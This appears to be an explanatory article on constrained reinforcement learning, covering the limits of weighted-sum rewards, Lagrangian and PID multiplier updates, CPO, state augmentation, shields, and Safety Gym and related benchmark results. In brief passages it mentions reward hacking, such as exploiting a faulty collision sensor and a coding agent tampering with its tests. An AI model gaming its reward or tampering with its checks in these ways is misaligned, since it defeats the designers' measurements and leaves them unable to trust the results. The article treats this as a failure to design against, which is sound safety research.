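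Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove more generally that a single reward based only on the current state and action can express a combination of several objectives only if that combination amounts to a weighted sum. Expressing a combination means ranking all policies in the order the designer wants. Such a reward cannot express the goal of maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another, except in trivial cases such as when every policy meets the minimum. It also cannot express giving one objective absolute priority over another.

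In the 30% example, the designer's approval rises as the probability of taking the risk goes from 0 to 0.3, then drops sharply. A weighted score changes in a straight line with that probability, so no choice of weights can make it peak at 0.3.

This definition is demanding. Skalse and Abate show that for any deterministic policy that acts on the current state alone, some reward makes that policy optimal. A designer who already knew the actions behind the (4, 4) policy could reward the agent for exactly those actions, though the reward would no longer be a weighted sum of the two goals. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter definition because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so a useful reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training is likely to find.

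A similar limit has been proved for caution about risk. A designer might prefer a guaranteed 5 points to a 50% chance of 11 points and otherwise nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. For the discount factors that designers normally use, no ordinary reward function can reproduce the standard formulas for risk aversion across all possible runs. Capping an average cost doesn't produce this caution either.

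### Why a suitable weight usually exists

Weights have a strong theoretical defence. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, some weighted sum has the same best value as the constrained problem, once the calculation includes the budget.

The proof relies on how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. For any two policies, some single stochastic policy has the average of their frequencies. In each state, it chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the state's averaged total. Returns are linear in the frequencies, so this policy's returns are the averages of the original two policies' returns. The set of achievable returns is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents, even though returns depend on the action probabilities in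 a complicated way.

For a budget d, define

D(λ) = the maximum over all policies of R − λ(C − d)

where R and C are the policy's expected reward and cost. Any policy within budget has C − d at or below zero, so subtracting λ(C − d) cannot lower its score. D(λ) is therefore at least as high as the best reward available within the budget, whatever the weight. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of D(λ) and that best reward.

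In the 30% example, D(λ) is 1 − 0.7λ for weights up to 1 and 0.3λ for weights above 1. Its lowest value is 0.3, at a weight of 1. The best reward within the budget is also 0.3, so the gap is zero.

In the second example, randomness lets the agent score higher on the first goal when it again needs at least 4 on the second. If λ is the weight on any surplus or shortfall on the second goal, the three policies score 10 − 4λ, 4 and 6λ. The highest of these scores is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 6. The best deterministic policy that meets the requirement gets 4 on the first goal, which leaves a gap of 2. The 60/40 mixture closes this gap by getting 6 on the first goal while still meeting the requirement.

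Paternain and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that at least one policy meets every requirement by some margin. They also show that restricting the agent to a neural network makes little difference, provided the network can closely approximate any policy. Under these conditions, changing the weights and changing the budgets trace the same Pareto front.

The result can fail if the designer doesn't know exactly how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which an uncertain transition probability leads to a gap above zero. The gap disappears when the probability has only one possible value.

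### The scalarisation fallacy

Training on the weighted sum may not produce the constrained optimum, even if the designer knows the right weight. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarisation fallacy" for the belief that it will. At the right weight, the constrained optimum is one of the highest-scoring policies, but it may be tied with infinitely many others. In the 30% example, the right weight is 1, and at that weight a policy that always takes the risk gets the same score as one that takes it 30% of the time.

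Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses each move one-third of the time, Alice breaks even whatever she does, so she could always play rock, but Bob could then switch to paper and win. An equal split is the only strategy of Alice's that Bob can't exploit. Similarly, the constrained optimum has to remain the right choice when the weight is free to change, and optimising with a fixed weight doesn't check for this.

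Two later papers on training algorithms make the same point. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the constrained problem may need a stochastic policy, while the weighted one always has a deterministic solution. Ding and colleagues warn against fixing the weight, even at its optimal value, because standard methods often return a deterministic policy that is worse than the constrained optimum.

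A small error in the agent's estimate of the cost also breaks the tie. At a weight of 1, the agent should always take the risk if it estimates the cost at 0.99 instead of 1, and never take it if it estimates 1.01.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more practical example. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at its base, which lies between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. If it chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place, which is the best possible result.

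No fixed rewards for being in each place reliably produce this behaviour. For simplicity, suppose both regions give the same reward. If that reward is higher than the base's, the robot gets the most reward by entering one region and staying there. If the base's reward is higher, the robot does best by returning to the base at every opportunity and spending half its time there, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If all three rewards are equal, every policy gets the same total. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that even methods that keep adjusting the weights do not, in general, settle on an optimal policy, although the robot's behaviour over the whole course of the adjustments can meet the requirements.

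An extra reward for randomness, such as the entropy term in one of Ding and colleagues' training methods, can break the tie. In the 30% example, adding 0.1 times the entropy of the agent's choice makes 30% the single best probability at a weight of about 1.085. The designer still has to find that weight, and the score is no longer just a weighted sum of reward and cost.

### Deep learning without stochastic policies

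The argument for weights depends on the agent being able to mix policies, and many other deep learning problems have no equivalent of mixing. For example, a developer who needs one network that fits in a phone's memory cannot meet the limit by averaging a large network with a small one. Ramirez and colleagues argue in their position paper that such problems may have no suitable weight.

Their example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1, its solution is x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. For any c above 1, the solution is x = 0, where sin x is 0 and meets the limit, but cos x is 1, its worst possible value. At c = 1, only these two end points tie, so no tie-breaking rule would give π/6.

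Constrained training doesn't automatically solve this problem. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that the simplest method of adjusting the penalty during training also fails to settle here, so they needed a stabilised version.

They also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. With an adjustable penalty, 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds they tried reached the target. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest. Unlike the cosine example, this result shows only that weights are hard to tune, and they concede that a finer search might well find a weight that works.

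Ramirez and colleagues consider several objections to using constraints instead of fixed penalties. Fixed penalties are simple and often good enough, while constrained training can oscillate, partly because it has to estimate the constraint from small batches of data. A model may also meet a requirement on its training data but break it on new data. They reply that penalties have the same problem, and that an acceptable trade-off is not enough when a requirement is non-negotiable.

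Some of the poor results from weighted sums may be due to the training method. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* found that combining the goals' learning signals early in each update made conflicting signals cancel out, removing 60 to 65% of their combined strength. Its method processes each goal's signal separately and applies the weights afterwards, which produced broader Pareto fronts than earlier methods on simulated control tasks. Better training can therefore recover trade-offs that weighted sums appeared to miss, but it doesn't change which policies have the highest weighted sum.

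### What the geometry means for reward hacking

These results concern what a designer can express, assuming that the reward and the cost measure the right things. They don't show that constraints stop reward hacking, and they don't help when the cost signal is faulty, as with the warehouse robot's collision sensor that missed light scrapes.

Constraints also lose their advantage in these examples when the designer wants to rule out a behaviour completely. With a budget of 0 instead of 0.3, the best policy is never to take the risk, and any penalty above 1 leads to the same policy. Moskovitz and colleagues note that weighted rewards generally come close to the constrained optimum when a limit is near the lowest or highest possible value. A designer who wants a coding agent never to tamper with its tests could therefore use a large enough penalty, provided the cost signal detects the tampering.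 A designer who will accept minor collisions up to a stated average has a stronger reason to use a constraint.

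## How is a constraint enforced during training, and how hard is it?

Most constrained training methods enforce a limit by changing the weight on a cost while the agent learns. They usually keep only the average cost within the limit, and often only towards the end of training. Stricter methods limit the cost in every episode or at every step, but they need more information, such as a running total of the cost so far or a reliable model of what could happen next.

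### What an average budget permits

Suppose a designer sets a budget of one violation per episode and runs two agents for 100 episodes each. The first commits one violation in every episode. The second commits no violations in 99 episodes and 100 in the remaining one.

| Measure | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average violations per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Share of episodes with more than one violation | 0% | 1% |
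| Average over the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 100 |
| Most violations in any episode | 1 | 100 |

The standard constrained problem limits only the first row, so both agents pass. A designer can limit one of the other rows instead. The survey by Wachi and colleagues covers several such versions, including a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, a budget that must hold in every episode with probability one, and a limit at every step.

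If breaking a rule earns much more reward in some episodes than in others, an agent with an average violation budget gains most by saving its violations for those episodes. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, saw a similar pattern in a simulated double pendulum, where good performance conflicted with low safety cost. Agents trained on an average budget favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the budget overall, but safety cost varied widely between episodes.

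### Fixed penalties and penalties on the excess

A fixed penalty doesn't guarantee that constraint violations stay below any particular level, during training or afterwards. Achiam and colleagues found that a penalty of 1 led to huge violations by a simulated four-legged robot, while a penalty of 5 stopped the robot from learning to earn any reward.

A different kind of penalty applies only to the excess over the budget:

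maximise R − c × max(0, C − d)

where c is the penalty rate. Take the warehouse robot with a budget of 3 collisions per shift. At c = 12, the slow policy scores 40, the medium policy 60 and the fast policy 75 − 12 × 5 = 15. Medium wins, as it does for every c above 3. An ordinary penalty of 12 made the robot drive slowly, because it also charged for the collisions that the budget allows.

Mathematicians call this an exact penalty, because a large enough rate reproduces the constrained solution. The reason follows from the zero duality gap. Let R* be the best reward within budget and λ* a weight at which D(λ) is lowest. Without a gap, every policy satisfies

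R − λ*(C − d) ≤ R*

A policy over budget gets a penalty of c(C − d). If c is above λ*, this penalty is more than λ*(C − d), so the policy scores less than R*. A policy within budget gets no penalty, and by definition its reward is at most R*. The constrained optimum therefore has the highest score.

An exact penalty can select a stochastic policy. In the example where the agent should take a risk 30% of the time, the score is p − c × max(0, p − 0.3), where p is the probability of taking the risk and c is the penalty coefficient. At c = 2, the score rises to 0.3 at p = 0.3, then falls to −0.4 at p = 1. It peaks at the budget because the penalty starts there, whereas a weighted sum changes at a constant rate with p and has no such peak.

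Penalising an excess in C is difficult because C is an average over many runs, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards within each run. If the designer penalises each run separately, a risky run has a cost of 1, which exceeds the budget by 0.7, so its penalty is 0.7c. The average score becomes (1 − 0.7c)p, and for c above about 1.43 the agent should never take the risk. The penalty then limits the cost of every run, which is stricter than limiting the average. To penalise the average instead, the training algorithm has to estimate the cost over many runs and apply a weight of c when the estimate is over budget and no weight when it is under.

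### Lagrangian training

Lagrangian training also responds to the measured cost, but it changes the weight gradually. The algorithm runs the current policy to estimate its average cost, improves the policy on the weighted sum R − λC, and then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here η is a step size that the designer chooses, and the multiplier never goes below zero.

Suppose the warehouse budget is an average of 5 collisions per shift, η is 0.4, and the robot immediately switches to whichever speed scores highest. The slow policy never scores highest, so it is not in the table.

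| Round | λ | Medium score | Fast score | Speed chosen | Collisions | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 75 | Fast | 8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 56.4 | 65.4 | Fast | 8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 52.8 | 55.8 | Fast | 8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 49.2 | 46.2 | Medium | 3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 51.6 | 52.6 | Fast | 8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 48 | 43 | Medium | 3 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 50.4 | 49.4 | Medium | 3 | 2.4 |

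After round 7 the multiplier is back at 2.4, and rounds 3 to 7 repeat indefinitely. Over those five rounds the robot averages exactly 5 collisions and 66 deliveries per shift, the best result the budget allows.

In every round the robot maximises a weighted sum, as it would under a fixed penalty, but here the weight on collisions, called the multiplier, changes with the number of collisions measured. If the firm doubled the value of a delivery, the multiplier would rise until it hovered around 6 instead of 3, and the average would return to 5 collisions.

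But the robot never learns a policy of driving at medium speed on 60% of shifts. If training stops after round 5, the robot always drives fast and has 8 collisions per shift. If it stops after round 6, the robot always drives at medium speed and makes 60 deliveries instead of 66. With a budget of 3, the problem disappears because the multiplier goes from 0 to 2 to 4 and stays there, with the robot driving at medium speed.

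Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the agent keeps acting while the multiplier keeps adjusting, the long-run average meets the requirements with probability one. The average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest possible gap between a measured cost and its budget. If every shift's collisions were within 4 of the budget, the average reward would be within 3.2 deliveries per shift of the best possible. The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, that the cost estimates are right on average, and that the agent finds a best policy for each multiplier.

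Neural networks meet the last assumption only roughly, since each update changes the policy by a small amount. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move while keeping its height below a limit. Progress looked smooth when averaged over several training runs, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. Averaging the network's parameters over time doesn't help, because a network with the average of two networks' parameters need not behave like a mixture of their policies.

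Some methods do settle on a final policy. Moskovitz and colleagues damp the cycling by replacing each gradient, the direction in which an update moves, with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. They show that changing only the multiplier's updates is not enough in general, so the policy's updates must change too. Their convergence proof covers problems with a convex structure, which a neural network policy lacks. *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal, 2019) treats the problem as a game against an opponent that picks whichever requirement the agent meets worst. Its version of Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, provably converges to an optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions.

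### PID control of the multiplier

Lagrangian training may exceed the budget many times even when it ends within it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace this to the update rule, which adds up past violations, a method engineers call integral control. The multiplier starts low, so the policy exceeds the budget before the penalty has grown, and the multiplier stays high after the policy is back within budget.

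Stooke and colleagues add two terms that engineers use in thermostats and many other controllers:

λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂)

Δ is the current excess over budget, I is the running sum of past excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three K values. If K_P and K_D are zero, this is ordinary Lagrangian training.

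Suppose the budget is 5 collisions and four successive measurements are 8, 7, 6 and 5. With K_I = 1 alone, the multiplier is 3, 5, 6 and 6, so the penalty is at its peak when collisions return to the budget. Adding K_P = 1 makes the multiplier 6, 7, 7 and 6, which is twice as high at the start and falling by the end. The third term, weighted by K_D, can raise the multiplier before any violation. If collisions rise from 2 to 4 and past excesses sum to zero, Δ is −1 and ∂ is 2, so with K_P and K_D both at 1 the multiplier is already 1.

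A large multiplier can also make the policy updates too big. Stooke and colleagues therefore train on (R − λC)/(1 + λ), which is still a weighted sum. At λ = 4 the reward has a weight of 0.2 and the cost 0.8.

In simulated robot tasks, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of settings. Raising K_I alone also removed it, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. These results are experimental, and Stooke and colleagues tuned the K values by hand. The method still limits only the average. Sootla and colleagues found that PID control made training steadier in their tasks but left the final results much like those of ordinary Lagrangian training.

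If the designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the correct multiplier is also 10 times higher, and an update rule with the same settings takes much longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by scaling the cost's gradient to the size of the reward's gradient. With this correction, varying the reward scale a hundredfold in one task barely changed the course of training.

### How normalisation changes the weights

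Language model training often adds another step that affects the weights. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it.

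*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a developer combines the reward and the costs into one score before normalising it, each component's influence on the update depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation within the group. Suppose the weights are 0.8 on the reward and 0.2 on one cost, and the standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.5. The products are 0.04 and 0.10, so the cost has 2.5 times as much influence as the reward, although its weight is a quarter as large.

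These influences also change during training. If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation in a group of eight answers is 0.5 with four violations, 0.33 with one and zero with none. Raising one multiplier also changes the spread of the combined score, which rescales every other term. A violation offsets the same amount of reward throughout a group, because the algorithm divides all the group's scores by the same spread. But the spread differs between groups, so the same violation can have a large effect on one prompt and a small effect on another.

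Girgis and colleagues normalise the reward and each cost separately, then apply the weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a typical difference in reward then has four times the influence of a typical difference in cost. As a side effect, rarer violations count for more. A single violation in a group of eight has a normalised cost of about 2.6, but if the group has four violations, each has a normalised cost of 1. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method no longer optimises exactly the original weighted objective.

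They first compared the two orders in a small gridworld, where an agent had to reach a goal while keeping two rates at or below 1%: how often it stepped on lava and how often its battery ran low. When they combined the scores before normalising, both rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they normalised first, the rates rose towards the limits, so the agent made use of the violations it was allowed, and results varied less between runs.

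The second test used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that plans routes for a simulated car. The constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each 99% of the time. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene in which the car breaks one of these rules or a traffic light rule.

| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
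|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the overall score itself | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, best fixed weights tried | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |

PPO-Lagrangian is an older constrained method that trains a second network, which GRPO doesn't need, to predict future rewards and costs. It did better on the harder, synthetic scenes. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, so other weights might have narrowed the gap. The constrained car also missed its targets. With separate normalisation, it stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% of real scenes, up from 78.9% before training but short of the 99% target.

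Training on the overall score made the car worse. That score gives zero to every answer that breaks a rule, so the model doesn't learn which failures were closer to acceptable. A softer constraint during training can therefore lead to better compliance than a strict rule written into the reward.

In the third test, language models solved school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required correct answers in the right format. Separate normalisation raised the share of correct answers from 64.0% to 71.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 75.1% to 80.2% at 3 billion, and from 73.1% to 88.7% at 7 billion. The largest model's answers also became about twice as long, because it no longer lost accuracy by shortening them. PPO-Lagrangian scored 60.4%, 64.2% and 89.1% at the same three sizes.

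### Limiting every update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, is designed to keep the policy within its cost budget throughout training. Each update searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the old policy and have an estimated cost within budget. The new policy must be close to the old one because the estimates come from the old policy's experience and become unreliable as behaviour changes.

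To make this practical for a neural network, CPO replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations around the current policy, then calculates the multiplier for this simplified problem. The step still follows a weighted combination of reward and cost, but CPO recalculates the weight for each step without waiting for violations to build up. It then shrinks the step if the estimated cost is still too high. If no nearby policy is within budget, CPO takes a step chosen only to lower the cost.

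Achiam and colleagues prove that, after an exact version of this update, the expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest allowed difference between the old and new policies and γ is the discount factor. The remaining term, ε, is the largest average change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose the next action. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed its budget by 140. To bring that down to 1, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller, and learning would be extremely slow.

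The bound describes a worst case, and in Achiam and colleagues' experiments the cost usually stayed close to the limit. A Lagrangian baseline had a spike in violations when one robot suddenly learned to run, because the multiplier took time to adjust. But the practical version of CPO relies on approximations and sampled costs that the proof doesn't cover. Achiam and colleagues suggest a safety margin, and in most of their tasks they increased the cost by the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues' survey lists no theoretical guarantee of safety for CPO or for the common Lagrangian and PID methods. Even the exact version of CPO limits only the average cost over episodes.

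### Adding the constraint to the state

An ordinary policy chooses actions based only on the current state, which usually contains no record of past violations. Adding this record to the state lets the agent adjust its behaviour as violations accumulate.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multiplier to the state. During training, the agent practises with many different multipliers and learns a good policy for each. After training, the multiplier keeps rising and falling with the measured results, and the agent switches to the policy it learned for the current value. A deployed warehouse robot would keep alternating between medium and fast, as in the table above, and average 5 collisions. It can switch immediately because it has already learned both policies. In ordinary Lagrangian training, the agent has to relearn its policy at each switch, which took about 8,000 updates in one of Calvo-Fullana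 and colleagues' examples.

In a test of the method, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The guarantee covers the average over a long run, so the agent can fall short for a while if it makes up for it later.

Sauté RL (Sootla et al.) adds the remaining budget to the state. If a robot may have 3 collisions per shift, the number starts at 3 and drops by one with each collision. The robot earns its usual reward until the number falls below zero, and then receives a large penalty at every step. It can therefore learn to drive faster when it has collisions left and more carefully when it has none.

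This turns the average budget into a budget for every episode. If the penalty is infinite and some policy avoids it with certainty, the best policy stays within budget with probability one. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so the guarantee is only approximate. In the double pendulum task, where the ordinary cost per step was between 0 and 1, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget. Penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 led to more episodes over budget, which Sootla and colleagues attributed to numerical problems in training.

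Sootla and colleagues' trained agents stayed within budget in every test episode of a simpler pendulum task, but went over in a few episodes of a harder robot navigation task. Staying within budget also reduced some agents' performance. The designer can change the budget without retraining by starting the count from a different number, which worked best when the agents had trained on a range of budgets. The method doesn't prevent violations while the agent is learning, and the tests used only one constraint at a time.

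Other methods use different penalties. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also records the accumulated cost, and can limit the average cost, the probability of exceeding the budget, or the average cost of the worst episodes. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces Sauté RL's infinite penalty with a bounded one, which makes it possible to prove limits on both the reward lost and the constraint violations during learning.

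### Masks and shields

The hardest constraints make it impossible for the agent to take a forbidden action. An action mask removes forbidden actions from the list before the agent chooses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a more general device called a shield, which can either remove unsafe actions beforehand or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe.

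A simple list of forbidden actions is often not enough, because an action may be harmless now but make an accident unavoidable later. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. If the warehouse robot needs 3 metres to stop from full speed, the shield must make it start braking at least 3 metres before an obstacle.

To build a shield, the designer writes the safety rule in a formal language and supplies a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. It finds all the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of them. The agent can still learn freely using all the other actions.

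The guarantee holds at every step from the start of training, however badly the agent has learned so far. Wachi and colleagues list ten methods for limits that hold with certainty at every step, and nine of them guarantee safety both during and after training. A shield's guarantee depends on its model including everything that could happen in the real environment. If the model assumes that people can't step out from behind the shelves, but they can, the robot may still hit someone.

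The rule also has to cover the right behaviour. A mask that switches off the robot's scanner at the loading door would stop it from scanning parcels there, whatever the reward, but the robot could still scan parcels in the right aisle and leave them on the wrong shelf.

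## What have safe reinforcement learning tests found about penalties and constraints?

In simulated control tasks, training with an adjustable multiplier usually brings the average cost close to its limit, while a fixed penalty does so only if the designer finds the right weight. On some tasks, a well-chosen fixed penalty works just as well. Constrained training also has its own failures: the multiplier may oscillate, the agent may exceed the cost limit for long stretches of training, or it may stay within every limit but neglect its task.

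### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym in 2019 so that researchers could compare constrained methods on the same tasks. A simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box to target positions, one after another. The robot is a point that can turn and move forwards or backwards, a car with two driven wheels, or a four-legged machine called Doggo. Its surroundings may contain hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins, and the layout changes each episode. Combining the three robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities gives 18 constrained environments.

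Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average total cost of 25 per episode, or 2.5% of steps. The simulator calculates the cost from the exact positions and contacts of the objects, so a robot can lower its recorded cost only by behaving unsafely on fewer steps. The other control tests described below also take their costs from the simulator. They show how well a training method enforces a limit, but they give the agent no faulty sensor to exploit.

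Ray and colleagues trained agents with five algorithms. Two were standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which do not take the cost into account. The other three were Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, and CPO, which recalculates the weight on the cost at every update. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO's result on each measure is 1.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the budget | Cost over all of training |
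|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian agents almost eliminated the excess cost but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. CPO kept most of PPO's reward, but its excess cost was still 59% of PPO's, and it exceeded the budget on nearly every task. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds its budget below any agent that meets it, so CPO's extra reward can't lift it above an agent that stays within budget.

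This contradicted Achiam and colleagues, who had found that CPO held its limits better than a Lagrangian baseline. Ray and colleagues blame errors in CPO's approximations and infer that the new tasks were harder than the old ones. They also left out the learned predictor of unsafe states that had given the original CPO a safety margin. They ran each method only three times per task, with settings tuned by hand, and caution that better tuning might change the results. However, the later benchmark *GUARD* (2023) found a similar pattern. Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, but had trouble learning to earn reward with robot arms. CPO and related methods kept their rewards high by sacrificing safety, especially on high-dimensional tasks.

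Results in Safety Gym also depended on the robot. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's reward with the point robot but 0.054 with Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing with Doggo. Doggo learned to walk and reach its goals when trained with standard PPO or TRPO, without constraints. A robot that barely moves meets few hazards, so it can stay within its safety limit without learning anything useful.

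Ray and colleagues compared constrained agents with agents that ignored the cost. They did not test a fixed penalty, so their results provide little evidence about whether constraints work better than penalties.

### Early comparisons with fixed penalties

Achiam and colleagues had made that comparison two years earlier. They rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay inside a region narrower than the circle. A penalty of 1 was far too weak and a penalty of 5 was too strong. This shows that the range of useful penalties can be narrow, but a value between 1 and 5 might have worked, since the only other value they tried was 50.

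*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) compared four fixed penalties (0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100) with an adaptive one on six simulated robots. Each robot had to keep its average torque (turning force) below 25% to prolong the life of its motors. Each cell in the table below gives the final torque, then the reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed penalty of 0.1 | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
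| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |

A fixed penalty of 0.1 was too weak for Humanoid and so strong for HalfCheetah that the robot earned no reward. For Ant, it worked about as well as the adaptive penalty. With the adaptive penalty, three robots ended below the limit and the other three slightly above it. The paper leaves open which method did better for Hopper, since the robot earned more reward with the adaptive penalty but went over the limit.

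On Walker2d, the robot trained with a fixed penalty earned more reward than the one trained with an adaptive penalty, and used much less torque. The robot trained with no penalty happened to meet the limit and earned far more than either, with over five times the reward of the adaptive-penalty robot. An ideal constrained method would have found that policy or a better one.

Some of the fixed-penalty results also reflect poor training. In the Swimmer task, the agent used more torque and earned less reward with a penalty of 0.1 than with no penalty. The best policy for a weighted sum can't be worse on both torque and reward than another available policy, so training must have stopped at a poor solution. The tests also compared the adaptive penalty with only a few fixed ones, none between 0.1 and 100, and a careful search might have narrowed the gap.

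A designer can also put the constraint on the reward and minimise the penalty. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) trained simulated robots to use as little force as possible while earning an average reward of at least 0.9 per step. These robots used less force than robots trained on the original reward, which included a fixed penalty for force. When a humanoid had to stand up, both methods produced a steady pose with much less jitter than training without a penalty. This approach suits tasks where the designer knows what performance is good enough.

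### Hand-weighted rewards as requirements are added

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Roy, Girgis and colleagues proposed constraints as an alternative to reward engineering, which means repeatedly adjusting a reward until the agent behaves as intended. They consider reward engineering slow and prone to reward hacking. They worked with the games company Ubisoft, which wanted to train computer-controlled characters.

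The main test environment, Arena, is a small map where an agent must reach a goal tile. To test hand-weighted rewards, the researchers imposed up to three requirements. The agent should look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They gave each requirement a penalty with seven possible weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and tried every combination of weights.

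| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met every requirement and performed well on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interfered with reaching the goal, so the agent met that requirement at all seven weights. But lava was often in the way, and most pairs of weights led either to violations or to poor navigation.

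Some decline is inevitable, because every weight has to be suitable at once. If a third of the weights suited each requirement and the requirements didn't interact, about 13 of the 343 combinations would have worked. None did, which suggests that the requirements made each other harder to meet, or that suitable weights lay between the values tested. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a smarter search would reduce the work. Given the zero duality gap, suitable weights may well exist, but the designer still has to find them.

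The simplest of the three parts of Roy and colleagues' alternative is to use indicator costs, which are 1 at any step where a given behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour, so the designer can set a budget directly, such as "in lava at most 1% of the time". With other kinds of cost, researchers have sometimes had to train an unconstrained agent first to find a reasonable budget.

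Indicators also make it easy to require the opposite behaviour by swapping the 1s and 0s. In an ordinary reward, replacing a penalty with a bonus can have side effects, because an agent that gets a bonus at every step may delay finishing the episode to collect more, while one that is penalised at every step may end it as soon as it can.

### Impossible budgets and idle agents

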